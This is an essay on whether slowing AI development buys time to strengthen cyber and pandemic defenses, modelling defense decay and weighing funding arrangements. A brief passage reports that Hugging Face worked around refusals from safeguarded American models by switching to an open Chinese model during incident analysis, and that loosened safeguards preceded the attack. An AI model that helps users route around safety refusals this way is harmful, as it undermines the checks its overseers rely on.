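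If a past crisis left defense at 8 and investment has fallen back to 1, defense at first decays by 1.6 units a year while defenders replace only 1. After a year, defense is down to about 7.5. If a new crisis raises investment to 4 when defense is at 5, defense reaches about 7.7 after a year, rather than 8, because the new defenses also start to decay. If investment then drops back to 1, half of the gain disappears in about three and a half years.

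A smaller permanent increase in investment eventually builds more defense than a one-year burst. Raising investment from 1 to 2 units a year costs an extra 3 units over three years, the same as the burst. At the end of the third year, defense is about 7.3 with the steady increase and 6.8 after the burst. The burst gives more protection in the first two years, which would matter if the danger were close.

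The model leaves out attackers, whose tools also improve. A defense level of 5 protects people less well once attackers have better tools. A slowdown that keeps those tools from attackers for a year therefore helps even if defenses don't improve, because people avoid the new danger for that year. In the model, money also becomes protection immediately, but a vaccine factory takes years to build.

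AI may change the decay rate too. Defense Daily's *ONCD Intelligence Lead Warns of AI Accelerating Cyber Attacks* reports a US official's warning that defenders can no longer keep to their traditional pace of watching for attacks and then writing detections for them. In the model, faster attacks raise δ. If a slowdown lowered δ from 0.2 to 0.1, the same spending would raise the defense level from 5 to about 5.5 in the first year and eventually to 10. Added time can therefore increase defense somewhat without more spending, but only if the slowdown affects the tools attackers use.

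### When delay is worth its cost

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith supports slowing AI mainly to give researchers more time for alignment. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity. He accepts that even a perfectly run slowdown has a downside, because people keep dying and the world keeps facing dangers, such as nuclear war, that a safe superintelligence might reduce.

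Carlsmith discusses an analysis in which Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, counts only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom finds that a delay of a few years at most is usually worthwhile, even if the initial risk of death from superintelligence is 99%, because the result depends mainly on how fast that risk falls with each year of delay.

Carlsmith also counts future generations, which makes him more favorable to delay. He puts the average person's chance of dying at about 0.75% a year, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks researchers could easily achieve that reduction each year for several years.

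Hardening matters to this calculation because it affects the 0.1% annual risk from other existential threats. Carlsmith warns that the risk of a biological catastrophe may rise as AI puts dangerous abilities in more hands, and that defenses may not improve fast enough to compensate. Suppose alignment research was cutting the risk from AI by 0.5 percentage points a year (another invented number). Delay would clearly be worthwhile if other existential risks stayed at 0.1% a year, but not if engineered pandemics pushed them to 0.6%. The second conclusion assumes, for simplicity, that safe superintelligence would end those other risks.

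Neglecting biodefense could therefore shorten the slowdown that alignment researchers want, so even people who care only about model safety have a reason to care about health budgets. Carlsmith also makes the converse point that a longer slowdown would be justified if people used weaker AI tools to reduce other dangers during it.

### Time is necessary

Extra time can be useful even if it isn't enough. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing AI, argues that even decades might not be enough for sufficient protection, which would need information security that could take years to build and alignment breakthroughs that nobody can schedule. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied to Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He agreed that slower AI progress would leave more time to develop and deploy defensive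 technology. That much is right, since nobody can replace a water utility's control system in a month.

In the same discussion Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants AI development halted, doubted that people build defenses ahead of time. He pointed out that even COVID-19 had not led to massive investment in them. *Pause For Thought*, an account of the 2023 debate over a six-month pause, presents the objection that such a pause would leave the world roughly where it began. The objection adds that the world might even be worse off, because chips would have kept improving and companies could use them to make a sudden jump.

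A pause of several years would avoid the first problem if defenders used it, but it would be hard to sustain. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stopped, a rival with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and a rival with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half. The requirement would probably fall more slowly during a pause, since researchers would have less computing power for experiments. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could sustain a pause for at least a few years, but he doubts that it could last for decades.

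A few years would be enough to repair a lot of software, but not to carry out the Biden administration's pandemic plan. If spending stayed the same, the model's defenders would still be at 5 when the slowdown ended.

### Fewer alarms, less spending

Carlsmith expects more political will to restrain AI as evidence of danger builds up and AI affects more people's lives. Funding for defenses also depends on attention to the danger. A successful slowdown would postpone the frightening events that create that attention, so it might weaken support for the defenses it was meant to allow.

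Recent politics supports the premise. In November 2026 a series of outages stopped US air traffic and disrupted banks and Microsoft services. MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act* reports that Moira Bergin, a senior Democratic aide on the House Homeland Security Committee, said the disruption had put pressure on members to respond. She linked the outages to the public's growing awareness of AI threats. But the transportation secretary told a Senate hearing the same day that a misconfigured router had stopped the flights. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that the country's top homeland security official had also ruled out cyberattacks and blamed aging computer systems.

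The router example is also a good reply to the objection. Old computers will keep failing and ransomware attacks will continue during a slowdown, so cyber defenders will still get warnings, though pandemic defenders may not.

It would still be a mistake to speed up AI in the hope that a scare would increase funding. In the model, a crisis that quadruples investment for a year leaves defense only about 0.4 above its old level a decade after spending falls back. The harm from the crisis could easily outweigh that gain.

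### Whether defenders need better AI

If defenders depend on AI, a slowdown holds them back too. In a passage that Kokotajlo quotes, Buterin argued that an AI industry able to cover the world's fields with factories by 2030 could also fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. In November 2026 Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the White House to speed up the development and deployment of AI tools for defense.

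The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how useful such tools can be. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wrote that it had detected and analyzed the attack largely with its own AI. But Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* that safeguards on American models hindered this work, so the company used an open Chinese model instead. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* points out that OpenAI had loosened the same kind of safeguard for the test that led to the attack. Hugging Face needed permission to use existing models more than it needed a new one. Companies could give defenders that permission during a slowdown.

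In biology, faster AI progress may help attackers more than defenders. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Richard Moulange summarizes a RAND study of this imbalance. Pathogens spread by themselves while vaccines need factories, and a vial of a dangerous pathogen costs far less than billions of vaccine doses. An attacker can choose any of more than 1,500 microbes known to infect people, and can keep trying until someone stops them. Defenders have more money and can work openly, but a tool that helps both sides equally, such as protein design, still leaves defenders at a disadvantage. Tools that trace an engineered microbe to the laboratory that made it, however, help almost nobody except defenders.

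Moulange supports defensive AI and wants biodefense scientists to get new models first. He complains that they often get them last. But he also warns that "the tool isn't the defence". He says researchers publish software that is supposed to speed up vaccine development without checking whether vaccine developers want it or can get it running in less than a month. He wants randomized trials of whether AI tools help expert defenders, similar to those that test whether chatbots help novices do laboratory work.

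*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that AI speeds up biology as a whole, so the knowledge needed to make an extinction-level pathogen would arrive sooner even if every model refused to help make one. If AI made a century of progress happen in a decade, officials would have much less time to notice each new danger and respond. One commenter objected that Claude Mythos had shown the opposite, since defenders with a short head start can patch every flaw it finds. That is possible in principle, but open-source maintainers fell far behind on patches.

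How much a slowdown sets defenders back therefore depends on what they lack. It barely affects a hospital that needs technicians to install patches, but it significantly delays a laboratory hoping that a future model will design an antiviral that works against many viruses.

### Companies and philanthropies

If governments neglect defense, AI companies and their wealthy founders may pay for it. Moulange expects businesses to turn tools into working defenses more reliably than governments, because customers pay only for something that helps them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls voluntary action by companies a "no-brainer", though he believes governments will also have to act.

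Companies have made large promises. In October 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit foundation pledged $25 billion to curing diseases and what it called AI resilience. It did not say how much would go to each or by when. Anthropic began Project Glasswing with up to $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Nvidia launched an industry security alliance after the Hugging Face incident, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

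Even if OpenAI's foundation spent its entire pledge on pandemic defense, the money would cover less than half of the $53.3 billion that US preparedness agencies say they could usefully spend from 2027 to 2029. Much of the pledge will presumably go to ordinary medical research. Anthropic's Glasswing pledge contained 25 times as much in credits as in cash.

Private money can also disappear faster than public money. In October 2022, a commenter in an online debate about pandemic policy listed the new Future Fund as one reason for optimism. The fund belonged to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed the next month, and the fund's staff resigned. AI philanthropy has a similar weakness, because most of the wealth of OpenAI's foundation is a stake in OpenAI. If a slowdown lowered the value of AI companies, it would also leave less money for building defenses in the added time.

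Companies also favor products that customers will pay for. Moulange recalls that GlaxoSmithKline spent 24 years developing a tuberculosis vaccine, then essentially shelved it in favor of a shingles vaccine that used the same technology. Philanthropies can help with that problem, as the Gates Foundation and Wellcome did by backing the vaccine coalition CEPI. They are less likely to fund disease surveillance or mask stockpiles, which need funding every year.

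### Whether a warning is enough

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, published in October 2022, Nate Soares disputed the common expectation that governments would act after an AI incident frightening enough to serve as a warning. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In early 2021 he had told colleagues to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI, but by his account his allies had achieved approximately nothing. If governments could not ban gain-of-function research after COVID-19, when only a handful of researchers wanted to do it, he saw little hope that they would restrain an industry with enormous economic forces behind it.

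Pandemic money dropped out of the Biden administration's social spending bill. One possible reason, given in a reply, is that supporters knew the right officials well enough to get the funding proposed but had done little to build public support and could not protect the money from competing interests.

On the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo replied to Soares (posting as So8res, 2022) that COVID-19 was only one case, and that governments sometimes manage a hard task while failing at an easier one. Commenters suggested examples including the year 2000 computer repairs, the slow spread of nuclear weapons, and the Nunn-Lugar program, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union. Nunn-Lugar is a strong example because Congress started it in 1991, without waiting for a terrorist to use a stolen Soviet warhead, and kept funding it for decades.

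One commenter recalled research by Anders Sandberg which found that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to ban advanced AI, but it matters less for hardening, because nearly everyone wants safer hospitals and the difficulty is getting someone to pay for them.

Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, both AI safety researchers, expected a warning to change the behavior of AI companies rather than governments. Eli Lifland, who now works with Kokotajlo, guessed a 75% chance of a warning, a 50% chance that safety advocates would have a good plan for it, a 35% chance that they would have enough influence to carry it out, and a 5% chance that the plan would prevent a catastrophe. Together, these give about a 0.66% chance of preventing a catastrophe this way, which he thought was fairly high for such a difficult problem. The guesses are rough, but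 they show how much depends on preparation before the warning comes.

Soares was partly wrong about gain-of-function research, since the US government did ban federal funding for the riskiest experiments in July 2026. But that was more than six years after COVID-19 appeared.

The Hugging Face incident fits Hubinger and Shah's prediction better, because OpenAI and Anthropic paused work within weeks. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* notes that little about the hack was new, which suggests that the attention an event gets doesn't reliably indicate how much new information it provides.

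Congress has moved more slowly. Democrats won both chambers in November. In *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, Starks (2026) expects them to scrutinize the cuts at the cybersecurity agency CISA. In *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, Johnson (2026) reports that House Democrats want investigations and new security rules for AI companies, while Republicans complain that the government does not enforce existing laws.

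House Republicans have introduced four bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. One would create a board at CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, similar to the board whose members the administration dismissed in January 2025. The new board could not enforce its findings. Another bill would start a pilot program to bring AI specialists into CISA. As ExecutiveGov describes them, none of the four would create a fund to repair systems at hospitals or utilities.

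A worse incident might persuade Congress to pay for one, but waiting for it is risky. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how changes in AI development could leave governments less able to restrain it later.

### Binding the money while people are paying attention

Supporters of hardening could use the months after a scare to set up arrangements that continue without further attention. In the model, these either keep I high or lower δ by paying for things that last. The table gives one encouraging and one discouraging case for each.

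| Arrangement | Where it worked | Where it disappointed |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-year fund | CDC used nearly all of its five-year global health security money | Congress took back about $27 billion in COVID-19 money in 2023 |
| Mandate | NIH's rules for recombinant DNA research, from 1976 | The White House withdrew software suppliers' security attestations |
| Liability | Card networks' fraud rule pushed stores to adopt chip readers | Most breached companies bear only a small loss |
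| Advance purchase | Gavi's $5 million deal for Ebola vaccine | The US anthrax vaccine contract of 2004 |
| Conditional restart | Recombinant DNA research, 1974 to 1976 | Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014 to 2017 |

A multi-year fund protects a program through quiet years, but only until it expires. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years, or about $560 million a year, for Project BioShield, which buys drugs and vaccines against threats such as anthrax and smallpox. After that, the program needed new funding from Congress each year, and in 2014 it got $255 million.

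At the December panel that MeriTalk covered, Rocky Campione, a former Energy Department technology chief, called for a fund to quickly test ways of using AI against cyberattacks. Those tests could show which tools work, but agencies would still need regular budgets to keep running them.

Mandates make the owners of dangerous or fragile things pay, so legislators don't have to find the money each year. In 1990, the year after the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska, Congress required tankers in US waters to have double hulls and phased out the last single-hulled ones by 2015. The rule outlasted public anger about the spill by two decades, and double hulls keep working even if people forget why they were required. Mandates also avoid a problem Bergin pointed out, that politicians like projects they can show to voters and it is "hard to do a ribbon cutting next to some security licenses".

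A mandate works less well when the organizations it covers lack money or staff. In June CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to patch their most dangerous flaws first. But Cantwell and Rounds warned, in a letter covered in *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026), that testing and installing patches across connected systems can take weeks or months and may disrupt essential services. A rural hospital under the same order would need help to comply.

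Making a company liable for everyone's losses can lead it to spend more on precautions, as the Gordon-Loeb model implies. Fear of lawsuits also drove some of the year 2000 computer repairs. But no company could pay for a pandemic that cost trillions of dollars, so the most it can lose is what the company is worth. Injured people may also have no one to sue if the attacker used a freely available AI model. Compulsory insurance would help when damages exceed what a company can pay, because insurers would demand precautions in advance.

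Advance purchase suits vaccines and other products that have no customers until a disaster happens. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for pneumonia vaccines for poor countries, and manufacturers began deliveries the next year. They already had suitable vaccines in development, so the promise probably did more to expand supply than to speed up research. BioShield's first large contract, worth $877 million, went to a small company, VaxGen, for a new anthrax vaccine. The government canceled the contract in 2006 after VaxGen missed a deadline. It didn't get the vaccine, but it lost little money because it had agreed to pay on delivery.

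If AI companies could resume development only when named defenses existed, they would have a reason to pay for other people's protection. There is little direct evidence for such a rule. The recombinant DNA pause is the closest precedent, because some experiments had to wait for a safer strain of bacteria. The government lifted the gain-of-function pause in return for a review procedure, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2021) reported that debate over the origins of COVID-19 had exposed weaknesses in that oversight. According to Platformer, OpenAI states in its policy that it will halt development of a model with critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI writes those standards itself, and they cover only its own systems.

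A law could instead require a company to show, before training a more capable model, that software makers had fixed most of the serious flaws its last model found in widely used programs. The company could not order volunteer maintainers to work faster, but it could hire people to help them. Inspectors could check the fixes without seeing the company's secrets. That would avoid a difficulty Carlsmith sees in international agreements, where China and the United States would have to reveal sensitive methods to prove that a new model was safe. The countries would still need a way to judge the model itself.

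Such a condition could also go wrong. People who want AI stopped could insist on defenses that nobody can finish, and a hospital whose upgrade was holding up a trillion-dollar company could demand a huge payment to complete it. Carlsmith warns against absolute standards, such as a formal proof of safety, because every extra year of delay has its own risks. Companies outside the agreement would also be catching up during the delay.

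Once the company had its permission, it would have no further reason to maintain the defenses it had paid for, and in the model they would start to decay at once. Carlsmith prefers restraint that applies again at each stage of development over a single long pause. Under that arrangement, a company that had paid to upgrade water utilities before training one AI model would have to show that the upgrades still worked before training the next.
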